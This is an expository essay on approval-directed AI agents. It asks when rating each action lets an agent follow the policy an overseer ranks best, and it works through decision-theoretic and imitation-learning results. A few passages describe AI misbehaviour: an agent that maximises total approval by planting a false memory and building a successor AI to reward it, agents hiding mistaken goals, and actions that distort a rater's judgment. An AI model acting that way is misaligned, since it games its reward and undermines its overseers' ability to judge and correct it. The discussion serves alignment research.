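# Whether locally endorsed actions add up to a globally endorsed policy

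## Two ways for an agent to act on an overseer's judgment

An agent acting on an overseer's behalf, such as a trustee, a secretary or an AI system running errands on a computer, can follow the overseer's judgment in two ways. It can, at each choice, take the option the overseer would rate highest, or it can look for the complete plan the overseer ranks highest and carry it out. The two procedures often lead to the same behaviour. Philosophers and economists have long studied cases in which separately sensible choices produce a bad overall result, and mathematicians have worked out conditions under which they produce a good one.

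Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend), published a well-known statement of the choice-by-choice procedure in December 2014. The essay is available as *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a website that hosts his writing on the subject. Christiano imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates what rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls Arthur approval-directed, in contrast with a goal-directed agent, which picks whatever action it expects to bring about some outcome. Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical. In the easiest version, Arthur has a system that answers questions in ordinary language, and asks it about each action: if Hugh understood the current situation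 and had a few hours to think, how good would he say this action is, on a scale from 0 to 1?

Before anything has happened, a second agent searches through complete rules of conduct for the one Hugh ranks first, and then follows it. Unlike Arthur, it never asks about single actions. Should Hugh expect the two agents to behave differently, and if so, which should he want?

### A trip to arrange

Suppose Hugh has to attend a wedding in Lisbon and leaves the arrangements to Arthur. Arthur first buys a plane ticket, either for a cheap flight that lands at midnight or a more expensive one that lands at noon. Hugh's sister then writes to say whether she is coming too. After that, Arthur books either a hotel beside the airport or a flat in the old town where the keys must be collected by eight in the evening.

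A *context*, or history, is everything that has happened up to a point at which Arthur must choose, such as "midnight flight bought, sister coming." The trip has five contexts: the start and the four combinations of a ticket with the sister's answer. *Local approval* is Hugh's rating of the actions available in a context, given one context at a time. With two actions in each context, he gives ten ratings. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every context it might reach. This trip has 2⁵ = 32 policies, though many are alike in practice, since an agent that buys the noon ticket never reaches the contexts that follow the midnight one. A *policy ranking* is Hugh's ordering of all 32 before the agent does anything. The number of policies grows much faster than the number of actions to rate. With twenty contexts of two actions each, Hugh would have forty actions to rate but more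 than a million policies to rank.

The midnight flight is a good buy if Arthur then books the airport hotel, but if he books the flat, Hugh arrives four hours too late for the keys. The flight's rating therefore has no definite value until Hugh assumes something about the later booking. This assumption is called the *continuation*. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) makes the dependence explicit. It uses the notation D^π(h·a) for the probability distribution over complete histories that results from starting in context h, taking action a, and following policy π from then on. Here, a is the action Hugh is rating and π is the continuation.

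Christiano's essay does not specify π. It advises Hugh to rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences. This is sensible, but the consequences of buying a ticket depend on a booking Arthur has not made yet. Hugh could assume the booking Arthur will actually make, the one Hugh would make himself, or the best one possible, and his rating of the same ticket can differ depending on which he assumes.

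How Hugh uses the rating scale matters even when no later choices are involved. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggests that Hugh could instead reward the action that was best given what Arthur knew, or make the ratings reflect the stakes, with a terrible score for crossing a bridge that collapses and a small penalty for needless caution. Scoring a collapse 0 and a detour 0.995 would be enough to keep Arthur off the bridge if a safe crossing still scored 1.

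Arthur considers only the rating of its current action. Christiano's *Optimization and goals*, on Arbital, explains why it would be bad for an agent to maximise the sum of Hugh's ratings over time instead. Such an agent would accept low ratings now to get high ratings later. In Christiano's deliberately silly example, the agent gives itself a false memory that the user asked for a new AI whose goal is to maximise the first agent's future reward. It gets an approval of 0 while it builds the new AI, but more than makes up for this afterwards. The agent is again goal-directed, with approval as its goal. Nor does maximising total approval amount to following the policy Hugh ranks highest, since he would presumably rank this one near the bottom.

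### Why rate actions at all?

Christiano's main reason is that a weaker overseer is enough. Hugh would have to evaluate a whole future to judge outcomes, and Christiano writes in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* that this future may span billions of years and contain worlds as alien to us as ours would be to the first farmers. To judge an action well enough to guide an AI, Hugh needs to know only what that AI knows. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond, and long enough reflection would reveal which. Hugh only has to work out which box is the better bet given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think.

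The hypothetical Hugh whom Arthur consults can also be better equipped than the real Hugh, who Christiano suggests may be away relaxing. He can spend far longer on a decision than would be practical in life, and use assistants and powerful computers. Arthur can advise him or oversee its own successor, so people could start with a simple agent and a simple overseer and strengthen both together.

Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh feels apathetic and rates everything superficially, the result is a lackadaisical agent, which somebody notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error. In a later note on act-based agents, his name for a family of designs that includes this one, he suggests that an agent can misread human preferences somewhat and still behave well enough, for example by asking the user what to do. Ryan Carey objected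 in a comment there that this may be true of actions people normally take, but that an agent that searches hard for the top-rated action can land on something strange and catastrophic. Christiano raises a similar worry in *Abstract approval-direction*, that a system trained on human ratings may come up with actions that distort the rater's judgment just by being seen. So the argument that mistakes do less damage looks good for agents that search weakly, but much less secure for those that search hard.

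Another risk is lock-in, where an agent with the wrong goal, or with bad enough starting beliefs, never corrects them. In a situation nobody foresaw, Arthur does what Hugh approves of in that situation, and if Hugh approves of changing Arthur's decision procedure, or even its overseer, Arthur makes the change. Christiano adds that the design needs no utility function (a numerical score for every outcome) and no particular theory of rational decision. This is attractive, but if the agent's design contains no orderly structure of preferences, any order in its behaviour must come from Hugh's ratings.

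Christiano acknowledges that Arthur is limited by the less able of Arthur and Hugh, because it takes an action only if the action looks good to both. At chess, Arthur will play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when they aren't the moves it ought to play. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, makes the same point (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, was Christiano's programme for building such agents). He argues that an AI inventing new technology will consider plans in terms its supervisor has never met, and that a learned imitation of the supervisor can't evaluate them. Byrnes rejects Christiano's programme but still thinks the underlying intuition is worth rescuing. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a version of the idea into a training method, and they accept a similar loss of performance in exchange for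 plans that people can follow.

An agent that works from Hugh's policy ranking does not escape this limit, because policies are harder to judge than actions. Abram Demski encountered this difficulty with a similar agent in *Policy Alignment* (2018). Demski wants a helper to do what the human would prefer, given the human's own beliefs and values. Suppose the AI expects a plan to turn out well, the humans expect it to turn out badly, and there is no time to settle the matter. An AI that has learned human values but trusts its own beliefs would go ahead, while Demski's would not. Demski's proposal is modeled on updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses its responses from the standpoint of its initial beliefs, so that its later self does not make choices the earlier self could predictably dislike. Demski puts the human in the place of the earlier self. Demski's formula scores one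 response to one body of evidence at a time, so ranking entire policies goes a step further. But the evidence may include a large stream of data that no human can follow. Demski considers ranking compact descriptions of policies instead, but concedes that this is not entirely satisfactory, since even a short computer program can baffle people. Demski first called the idea "policy approval" but dropped the name because it sounded too much like Christiano's agent, which Demski regards as something different.

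### "If Hugh is coherent"

If local approval and the policy ranking always led to the same behaviour, the choice between the designs would be a matter of convenience, and rating actions would be much more convenient. Christiano comes close to asserting, in passing, that they do. He is discussing the calculations Arthur has to perform in order to predict Hugh, and he does not want Arthur to select them in pursuit of some hidden goal. So he proposes that Arthur perform a calculation because Hugh would rate that step highly as well. He says that if Hugh is coherent, steps that he rates highly lead to "overall behavior that Hugh would approve of", just as steps that maximise some quantity X lead to behaviour that maximises X.

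The comparison with X is less helpful than it seems. Steps that each gain as much X as possible immediately do not in general produce the most X overall. For example, a chess player who always captures the most valuable piece available will lose to anyone who sets traps. The comparison does hold if a step "maximises X" when the largest total of X can still follow from it, provided the agent goes on to make the later choices that produce that total. But this definition evaluates a step together with a continuation, not on its own.

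The claim depends mostly on the word "coherent", which Christiano does not define. It might mean only that Hugh's ratings within a single context form a consistent ordering. It might mean that his verdicts in different contexts fit together, or that the ratings he gives on Friday are the ones he would have endorsed on Monday. Or it might mean that his ratings agree with his policy ranking, in which case the claim is true by definition. A more useful condition on Hugh's preferences would be one that can be checked without already knowing that the steps add up, and Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that one such condition is enough. It is also unclear what approval requires, since Hugh might find a course of conduct acceptable without ranking it first.

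Christiano notes that an agent composed of approval-directed subsystems is not the same as a single approval-directed agent, because the composite may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand. He considers this a merit. He also says that probably the most important question for further work is whether anyone can realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour arising within it.

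The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general difficulty, which also arises outside AI, as a dynamic choice problem. A person has such a problem when a series of choices serves her concerns badly even though each choice seems perfectly well suited to them. She may know what her options lead to, and her large, lasting concerns may stay the same throughout. The problem arises because her choices are spread out over time. If Hugh is prone to such problems, handing the choices to Arthur does not solve them. Arthur takes each action because Hugh would rate it highest, so a series of ratings that would have led Hugh to a bad outcome leads Arthur to the same outcome.

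The coherence claim can fail in at least these ways:

- Hugh rates an action on the assumption of one continuation, and Arthur then follows another.
- Hugh cares about some feature of the policy as a whole, and no single action has that feature.
- The benefit comes from Arthur's being disposed to act in a certain way, while the act itself, when its moment arrives, brings only a cost.
- Hugh's preferences shift as a choice draws near, and he approves a departure from the plan he ranked first.
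- Hugh judges a gamble differently once part of it has resolved, even though he had allowed for that result beforehand.
- Hugh's verdicts run in a circle and leave no action on top, a possibility that Christiano meets in Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons* by treating the verdicts as payoffs in a two-player game.
- Hugh finds some options neither better nor worse than one another nor equally good, and a string of permissible choices among them ends in something worse than he could have had.
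- Hugh has a goal so vague that no single action makes or breaks it, and he excuses every lapse.
- Arthur must act in one context without knowing what it does in another, and actions that are each best given the rest turn out to be poor together.

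## When approving each action yields the best policy

These failures are avoidable. Under mathematically precise conditions, an agent that takes the top-rated action in every context follows a policy the overseer ranks first. The example of a small purchase shows how this happens and how one wrong guess about later choices can prevent it.

### A boiler to replace

Hugh's boiler is failing, and a local installer has offered him a contract. Arthur can sign it now, which would be worth 6 to Hugh, or let it lapse and get quotes from other firms. The quotes are equally likely to bring a good offer or a bad one. Buying is worth 10 if the offer is good and 0 if it is bad. In either case, Arthur can instead keep the old boiler running for another winter, which is worth 4.

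*Backward induction* starts with the last decision and works backward. Buying is worth 10 if the offer is good and 0 if it is bad, while waiting is worth 4 either way, so the best choice after getting quotes is to buy if the offer is good and wait if it is bad. Good and bad offers are equally likely, so getting quotes and then choosing this way is worth 7 on average. Signing is worth only 6, so this is the best policy.

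Hugh's rating of the first step depends on the continuation he assumes, and there are four possibilities:

| What Hugh assumes Arthur will do next | Value of getting quotes | First step Hugh approves |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a good offer, wait on a bad one | 7 | Get quotes |
| Buy either offer | 5 | Sign |
| Wait on either offer | 4 | Sign |
| Wait on a good offer, buy a bad one | 2 | Sign |

Suppose Hugh assumes that Arthur will buy whatever the firms offer. He values getting quotes at 5, so he approves signing and ends up with 6, when he could have had 7 by getting quotes. His ratings of the later choices would have been good, since he would have told Arthur to wait if shown a bad offer. But he failed to predict this, so he based his first rating on a continuation that his later ratings would not have produced.

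Hugh's first rating is accurate when it assumes what Arthur will actually do afterwards, so assuming the best continuation doesn't always correct it. If Arthur has a defect that makes him buy any offer, getting quotes is worth 5, and Hugh is right to have him sign. When an agent always takes the top-rated action, Hugh can predict its later actions by backward induction. He rates the last choices first, because no actions follow them, and then uses those ratings to rate each earlier choice.

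Hugh can also start from a wrong continuation and correct it in rounds. In each round he rates every action on the assumption that Arthur will follow his current policy afterwards, and Arthur then switches to the top-rated action in every context. If Arthur begins by signing, and would buy any offer he got, the first round changes only his response to a bad offer, which is now to wait. In the second round getting quotes is worth 7, so Arthur stops signing. With T steps this takes at most T rounds, because each round settles the choices at one more step, counting back from the end. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* covers this procedure, called policy iteration, for problems that never end and in which later rewards count for less. It proves that no round makes the policy worse from any state, and that each round shrinks the largest remaining error in the value of an action by at least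 a fixed proportion.

### Changing one action at a time

Suppose Arthur's policy is to sign, and to wait if he ever has quotes. Judged from the start, no single change improves this policy. Switching to getting quotes lowers the value from 6 to 4. Changing what he would do with a good offer makes no difference, because he never sees one. To do better, he must both get quotes and buy the good offer. An overseer who tried one change at a time and always judged the result from the start would be stuck with this policy.

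The *one-deviation test* avoids the problem by judging each change from the context in which it happens. Given a good offer, buying yields 10 and waiting yields 4, so Arthur's policy fails the test in that context, even though he never reaches it. Once he corrects that entry, getting quotes is worth (10 + 4)/2 = 7, and the policy fails at the start as well. The test has to cover contexts the policy never reaches because what Arthur would do in them determines the value of the actions that lead to them, and one bad entry can make a good action look bad.

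If a policy passes the test in every context, no combination of changes improves it (the *one-deviation principle*). Testing each context takes far fewer comparisons than ranking whole policies. With twenty contexts and two actions in each, it takes only twenty.

Battigalli (2026), in *Rational Planning in Multistage Games*, proves the principle for finite games in two steps. First, a strategy passes the test at every history exactly when backward induction could have produced it. Second, backward induction could have produced it exactly when no other strategy does better from any history onward. Battigalli treats passing the test as the more basic idea of rational planning. It is a kind of equilibrium within one person, who can predict what she will do later and chooses now accordingly. Such a plan is also the best plan as a whole, but this is a further fact, which Battigalli ties to *dynamic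 consistency*, meaning that the plan she prefers beforehand is still the one she prefers when the time comes to carry it out.

### One preference for every context

Battigalli's players maximise expected utility. Colaço Carr and colleagues get the same result from weaker assumptions. They start with a preference between probability distributions over complete histories. The preference must be transitive and complete, where complete means that Hugh finds one of any two distributions at least as good as the other. It must also be *consistent*, meaning that if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble that gives B with some probability and C otherwise is at least as good as the same gamble with A in place of B.

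The same preference has to apply in every *attainable* context, meaning one that arises with positive probability under some policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues call a policy optimal if, from each of these contexts, following it is at least as good as following any other policy. This is a stricter requirement than ranking first before the agent acts.

Write X ⪰ Y for "Hugh finds X at least as good as Y". As before, D^π(h·a) is the distribution that results from taking action a in context h and then following π. D^π(h) is the one that results when π chooses the action at h as well. Their theorem has two parts. Under the conditions above, an optimal policy exists, and it never needs to randomise. And any policy π is optimal if it satisfies

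D^π(h) ⪰ D^π(h·a)

for every attainable context h in which the agent still has a choice, and every action a. The inequality is the one-deviation test. It is also what Hugh checks when he rates the actions in a context with π as the continuation.

The proof works backward from the end. When no choices remain, all policies give the same result, so none beats π. Now assume that no policy beats π from any context one step later than h, and suppose a rival policy takes over at h. The rival picks an action, perhaps at random, this leads to a new context, and the rival continues from there. Its result from h is therefore a mixture of its results from the possible next contexts.

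The proof replaces the parts of that mixture one at a time with what π would achieve from the same next context. By assumption, no part gets worse. Consistency then implies that each replacement, with the other parts fixed, makes the mixture as a whole no worse. By transitivity, the mixture is no worse after all the replacements.

After the replacement, the agent takes the rival's action at h and then follows π. If the rival randomises, the result is a mixture of several distributions D^π(h·a). Since there are finitely many actions and Hugh's preference is complete and transitive, one of these distributions is at least as good as all the others. By consistency again, mixing it with the others cannot give anything better. π does at least as well as this best single action because it passes the one-deviation test at h. By transitivity, no policy does better than π from h. The same argument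 then applies one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

In the boiler problem, one rival policy is to get quotes and buy on any offer. Changing this policy to wait after a bad offer raises its value from 5 to 7, which is the value of the best policy.

The proof also assumes that Hugh has a single preference throughout, because it uses comparisons one step later as premises for the comparison at h. If Hugh judged the bad offer by one standard in January and by another when it arrived in March, the premises would be about his March standard and the conclusion would be about his January standard, so the conclusion would not follow.

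Ties do no harm under these conditions. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that the set of best actions in a context is the same whichever optimal policy is followed afterwards, and that a policy is optimal exactly when it picks from these sets in every attainable context. So Hugh could give Arthur a list of the best actions for each context and let him choose among them by tossing a coin. This assumes that Arthur can tell the contexts apart, which an agent with limited memory may not be able to do.

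Three conditions make Christiano's remark that a "coherent" Hugh can rely on step-by-step approval precise enough to check. Hugh's preferences between gambles must be complete, transitive and consistent, the same preferences must underlie all his ratings, and each rating must assume what Arthur will actually do next and thereafter. The last condition is probably the hardest to meet in practice, because it depends on how Hugh predicts Arthur will act rather than on Hugh's values.

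### A ranking with no policy that is best everywhere

Completeness and transitivity, the usual textbook marks of rational preference, are not enough by themselves. Colaço Carr and colleagues give a small counterexample, restated here with a light and a button in place of their symbols. The light starts green. The agent either presses the button or leaves it alone. Whatever the agent did, the light then comes up green or red with equal probability, and the agent gets one more chance to press.

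Hugh's preference is odd. If the sequence is certain to have opened with green, no press, green, he wants as many presses as possible. Under any other distribution over histories, he wants as few as possible on average. Every distribution gets a number, so his ranking is complete and transitive.

Before the agent acts, no policy can make that opening certain, because the second light is random. Hugh's favourite policy is therefore never to press, which scores 0. But if the agent holds off and the second light comes up green, the opening is certain, and pressing now scores 1 while holding off scores 0. So no policy is best both from the start and after the green light.

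An agent that followed local approval would leave the button alone at first and press it if the light came up green again. This policy passes the one-deviation test in every context, but it scores −1/2 from the start because it presses once in half of all cases, and Hugh ranks never pressing above it. Following Hugh's approval of each action therefore leads to a different policy than following his ranking of whole policies, even though he rated every action correctly by his own standards and predicted the continuation exactly.

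Hugh's preference fails the consistency condition. When both histories are certain, he prefers "green, no press, green, press" to the same history without the final press. But if each is mixed with some chance of a history that opened with red, he prefers the one without the final press. Hugh is a contrived example, but real people's preferences also sometimes reverse when both options gain a shared element of risk.

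### Preferences that no score can express

Consistency is a weaker requirement than the conditions behind expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a preference between gambles amounts to maximising the average of some numerical score exactly when it is complete, transitive, and meets two further conditions, which Colaço Carr and colleagues call *convexity* and *interpolation*. Convexity means that mixing the same third option into two gambles neither reverses nor erases a preference between them. Interpolation means that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. An overseer can violate either of these and still meet the theorem's conditions.

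Suppose Hugh wants the safest boiler and considers price only when choosing between equally safe ones. No discount makes up for any extra risk, so scoring each history with a single number can't reproduce his ranking. His preference is still consistent, and step-by-step approval gives him the best policy.

Or suppose Hugh regards a gas leak as unacceptable. He ranks every policy with no chance of a leak above every policy with some chance. He ranks the safe policies by expected value and the unsafe ones only by how likely a leak is. This preference is also consistent, but mixing the same chance of a leak into two safe policies can make him indifferent between them even if he preferred one before. Imagine that every available policy carries the same unavoidable 1% chance of a leak at the first step. At the start, Hugh is indifferent between all of them because they are equally unsafe. If no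 leak occurs, he again cares about getting a good boiler cheaply. An agent that searched for Hugh's top-ranked policy at the start could pick one that pays double for a bad boiler, because that policy ties for first place. An agent that followed his ratings in each context would not, so here local approval guides the agent better than the policy ranking does.

When a numerical reward does express Hugh's preference, the theorem turns into a familiar result. Richard Bellman's optimality equations, the basis of much of reinforcement learning (training by reward), describe the best policy by a recursion:

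V(h) = max over a of [ r(h) + Σ ρ(o | h, a) · V(h·(a, o)) ]

V(h) is the value of context h, r(h) is the reward received there, and ρ(o | h, a) is the probability of observing o after taking action a. The sum runs over the possible observations. For the boiler, where all the value arrives at the end, this gives V(start) = max(6, ½ · 10 + ½ · 4) = 7. Colaço Carr and colleagues derive the equations as a corollary. Their r may depend on the entire history, which is less restrictive than the usual assumption of a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state.

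### Just before and just after each action

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) has the agent compare *prospects*, each made up of a state and the policy to follow from there. One reason is that a finished history is hard to judge. If Arthur drove across a bad bridge and arrived safely, it is unclear whether Hugh should judge what happened or what could have happened. If Arthur narrowly avoided trouble, Hugh would also have to guess how Arthur would have handled it. Using a distribution over histories avoids some of this difficulty because the comparison still includes the bad cases.

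Pitis states seven axioms. The first four (asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity) are those of expected utility theory. Under the fifth, the agent is indifferent between two policies that produce identical behaviour from a given state, so what a policy prescribes for situations it never reaches does not affect how good it is. This is compatible with the rule that the one-deviation test must cover such situations, because what the policy prescribes there does affect the value of a deviation that would lead to them.

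The sixth axiom, dynamic consistency, requires Hugh to rank plans for handling quotes the same way just before Arthur requests them and just after, when no firm has answered yet. Pitis deliberately lets Hugh's preference between plans change once an answer arrives, and it often should. For example, before any answer arrives, buying any offer (5) is a better plan than waiting whatever happens (4), but it is worse after a bad offer.

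An overseer of the kind Colaço Carr and colleagues describe satisfies the sixth axiom automatically, because its preferences depend only on the distribution over complete histories, and sending the requests doesn't change that distribution. Independence then plays the role that consistency played in the induction proof. If one plan is at least as good as another after every possible answer, then by independence it is at least as good before the answers arrive, and by dynamic consistency it was at least as good before Arthur sent the requests.

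From the first six axioms Pitis derives a relative of Bellman's equation. If Π is the policy the agent follows after taking action a in state s, then

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

where E[U(s′, Π)] is the expected utility from the next state onward, R is a reward, and Γ is a positive multiplier. Because Γ is positive, any improvement in the expected value of the continuation is also an improvement from today's standpoint. The usual model in reinforcement learning instead fixes the multiplier at a constant discount factor below 1. Pitis lets it vary with the state and the action, and even exceed 1 in places.

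This allows for preferences that the usual model cannot represent. In one example, a traveller walks forever along one of three parallel cliff paths, and can jump down to a lower path but never climb back. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. No three-state model with a fixed discount factor fits these values together with reasonable values for jumping down at various points, yet the preferences satisfy all seven axioms. So step-by-step choice does not depend on standard discounting.

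Pitis admits that in practice there is no obvious way to find out anyone's preferences between prospects that begin in different states, because an agent only ever chooses between prospects that begin in the state it is in. An overseer like Hugh would have to imagine those preferences.

### Tasks without a last step

Backward induction needs a last step to start from. Colaço Carr and colleagues assume there is one, reasoning that people who rate an AI's behaviour see only records of finite length. Without a last step, a bad policy can pass the one-deviation test.

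Suppose Arthur looks after a fund that pays Hugh 1 if Arthur saves every day forever, and nothing if he ever spends. If Arthur's policy is to spend every day, saving on just one day doesn't help, because he still spends on the others. Saving on ten days or a million doesn't help either. Only a change to infinitely many days can help, and the test does not cover such changes.

Pitis's seventh axiom, *horizon continuity*, excludes such cases. It requires that if an agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of following the first policy forever as n grows. In the fund, saving for n days and then spending is worth 0 for every n, while saving forever is worth 1, so the axiom fails. It holds when the reward per step is bounded and later rewards are discounted by a constant factor below 1 per step, because rewards after a large enough n then contribute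 almost nothing.

Battigalli extends the one-deviation principle to infinite games on similar grounds. The payoffs must be continuous when differences in later actions are given less and less weight, and the set of possible histories must meet a technical condition. If some strategy beats the one being tested, it also does so in a long enough finite version of the game. The ordinary principle then implies that changing a single action would improve the tested strategy.

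### Ratings that are slightly off

So far Hugh's ratings have been exact. If they are numerical, we can also bound the loss from small errors. Let V*(h) be the value of following the best policy from context h, and let Q*(h, a) be the value of taking action a in h and then following the best policy. The *shortfall* of an action is V*(h) − Q*(h, a). If Arthur has T steps and his action at each step has a shortfall of at most e, then the value of his policy is at most Te below that of the best policy.

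To see this, let W_t be the value, from the start, of letting Arthur choose the first t actions and giving the rest to the best policy. W_0 is then the best achievable value and W_T is the value of Arthur's own policy. The total loss splits into T pieces:

W_0 − W_T = (W_0 − W_1) + (W_1 − W_2) + … + (W_{T−1} − W_T)

The two arrangements compared in W_{t−1} − W_t both let Arthur choose the first t − 1 actions and both follow the best policy after step t, so they differ only in who chooses at step t. This piece is therefore the average shortfall of Arthur's action at step t over the contexts he reaches, which is at most e. The T pieces sum to at most Te.

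The total loss exactly equals the expected sum of the shortfalls along the agent's own path. This is a form of the *performance difference lemma*. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) gives it in this finite-horizon form, and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) traces the lemma to Ronald Howard in 1960 and to Sham Kakade and John Langford in 2002. In the boiler example, if Arthur gets quotes and buys any offer, he has no shortfall at the start, none with a good offer, and a shortfall of 4 with a bad one, which he meets half the time. The expected sum is 2, which equals his total loss of 7 − 5. The limit Te cannot be tightened, because an agent that overpays by a pound on each of a hundred separate purchases loses exactly a hundred pounds.

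The shortfalls must be measured against the best continuation. When Hugh expected Arthur to buy anything, his ratings gave signing no shortfall, but signing still left him 1 worse off. If each of his ratings is within δ of the true Q*, he can overrate the action he picks by at most δ and underrate the best one by at most δ, so he loses at most 2δ per step and 2δT over T steps. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the matching result for endless problems with discount factor γ, where the loss is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, this equals the bound for 100 steps.

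None of this carries over to the overseer for whom a gas leak is unacceptable. For him, an action that adds a one-in-a-million chance of a leak is a serious error because it moves the whole policy from the safe class to the unsafe one. Given his preference, exact step-by-step approval is guaranteed to work, but nearly exact approval is not.

### Agreeing with the overseer 99% of the time

Shortfalls in value are hard to observe. Counting how often Arthur does what Hugh would have done is much easier, but the count is a poorer guide. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied learners that copy an expert from demonstrations. Such a learner sees only the situations the expert gets into, so its first mistake may land it in one that no demonstration covers, and it may go on making mistakes from there. If it errs at a rate ε in the expert's situations, and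 the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note that this bound is tight, since some problems do produce losses that grow with the square of T.

With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, T²ε is 100, which is the most any policy can lose in 100 steps, so the bound excludes nothing. If the learner had the same error rate in every state it reached, and each error added 1 to its loss without affecting later steps, its expected loss would be only Tε = 1. A tightrope walker who slips with probability 1% at each step and cannot get back on has an expected loss between these two values. The chance of 100 clean steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, and on average the walker spends about 37 of the 100 steps off the rope.

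The earlier bound of Te is consistent with this because e already includes the loss from whatever follows an action. A slip on the tightrope's first step is one disagreement with the expert, but its shortfall is 100. Ross and colleagues connect the two ways of counting. If the learner errs at rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, and no single error loses more than u when the expert takes over afterwards, the learner loses at most uTε. Where an expert could recover within a few steps, u is small. On a tightrope, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound T²ε again. So Hugh learns little from a report that Arthur agrees with him 99% of the time until he knows whether agreement was measured in the situations Arthur reaches or the ones Hugh reaches, and how much is lost in the other 1%.

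The T² bound also requires ε to count outright disagreements. With other common measures of error, the growth can be much faster. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a small error on the demonstrations can compound like 2^T when the learner acts only on the current state. A learner that commits to k actions at a time can limit the growth to about (k + 1)^(T/k). For 20 steps and k = 5, 2^T is roughly a million, while (k + 1)^(T/k) is 1,296.

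Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) to remove the mismatch between the situations the expert encounters and those the learner encounters. It trains a policy on demonstrations, runs it, asks the expert what to do in each situation the policy reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the resulting policies loses no more than uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate of the best available policy on the situations the learner visited. The method beat earlier ones at a kart-racing game and at Super Mario Bros. An approval-directed agent starts with something like this arrangement, because Hugh rates actions in the contexts Arthur is in.

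In 2024 Dylan Foster and colleagues showed that asking the expert along the way has less of an advantage than it had seemed to. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), by Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, restates the result for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. A learner can study recorded demonstrations alone, choose the policy that gives those records the highest probability, and lose at most about R · log N / n, where R is the largest possible total reward, N the number of candidate policies and n the number of demonstrations. This bound does not depend on T, the length of the task. A learner that errs in 1% of steps still departs from the expert in about 63% of hundred-step runs, and the new analysis, which compares entire runs, counts all of those departures. But a learner can get its error rate low enough for a long task without seeing more demonstrations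 than it would need for a short one. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) lists two of the conditions for this result: the total penalty must not grow with the length of the task, and the learner must use the same parameters at every step.

The expert's own policy must also be among the candidates, and a small learner may be unable to represent it. Viano and colleagues show that the learner then only has to be able to represent how much each action is worth if the expert carries on afterwards, as long as it can question the expert in the situations it reaches. Hugh would give this rating if he assumed that he would take over from Arthur after the action. If the learner has only recorded demonstrations, being able to represent these values is not enough, and the number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's possible policies. In their experiments,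 they shrank the learner's neural network relative to the expert's, and the method that combined values with questions performed better than those that used only one.

Experts also make mistakes, as Hugh will. Sriraman and colleagues consider an expert who acts well but slips with probability η at each step, and a learner meant to match the expert without the slips. If the learner has only recordings, the number of demonstrations it needs grows exponentially with the task's length, T. At η = 10%, only about one in 38,000 recordings of 100 steps is free of slips. If the learner can ask the same expert what to do in the situations it reaches itself, the number of rounds it needs grows only with the square of T. The researchers tested both approaches on sums of 31 numbers, with a teacher whose steps they corrupted 20% of the time, and on school mathematics problems, with a teacher made more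 random than usual. With these noisy teachers, asking worked much better than learning from recordings on both tasks.

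## Policy rankings that cannot be split into separate verdicts

Suppose Arthur steers a delivery cart around an office building. Each delivery takes the cart down one of two corridors, with equal probability, and Arthur can keep it to the left or right. Hugh doesn't mind which side the cart uses, but he wants it to use the same side in both corridors so that people know where to walk. He therefore ranks the policies left-left and right-right joint first, and left-right and right-left joint last. This ranking is complete and transitive, but no way of rating the action in each corridor separately reproduces it.

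To see why, suppose Hugh uses a Markov reward, which here means one score for each side of each corridor. The value V of a policy is the average of the two scores it earns, so

V(left-left) + V(right-right) = V(left-right) + V(right-left)

because the same four scores appear on both sides of the equation. If left-left and right-right both have the highest value, M, the mixed policies have values that add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both equal M. A cart that keeps left in one corridor and right in the other then counts as optimal too.

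Skalse and Abate (2024) prove the general rule in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A set of policies is the set of optimal policies for some Markov reward exactly when it contains all the policies, and only those, that always pick from a list of permitted actions for each state. Given such lists, Hugh can create the reward by scoring permitted actions 0 and all others −1. Conversely, all optimal policies for a Markov reward share the same action values, so the permitted actions in each state are those with the highest value, and any policy that always picks from them is optimal. The paper gives "always go in the same direction" as an example of a task that breaks the rule. On a grid of twelve squares, only four policies do this, but lists that permit all four also permit every other policy, nearly 17 million in total.

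Colaço Carr and colleagues found that preferences meeting their conditions have the same structure of separate lists. Hugh's wish about the corridors fails their consistency condition. If he found keeping left in the first corridor at least as good as keeping right, consistency would require him to rank left-right at least as high as right-right, which he does not. If he found keeping right at least as good, consistency would require him to rank right-left at least as high as left-left, which he also does not.

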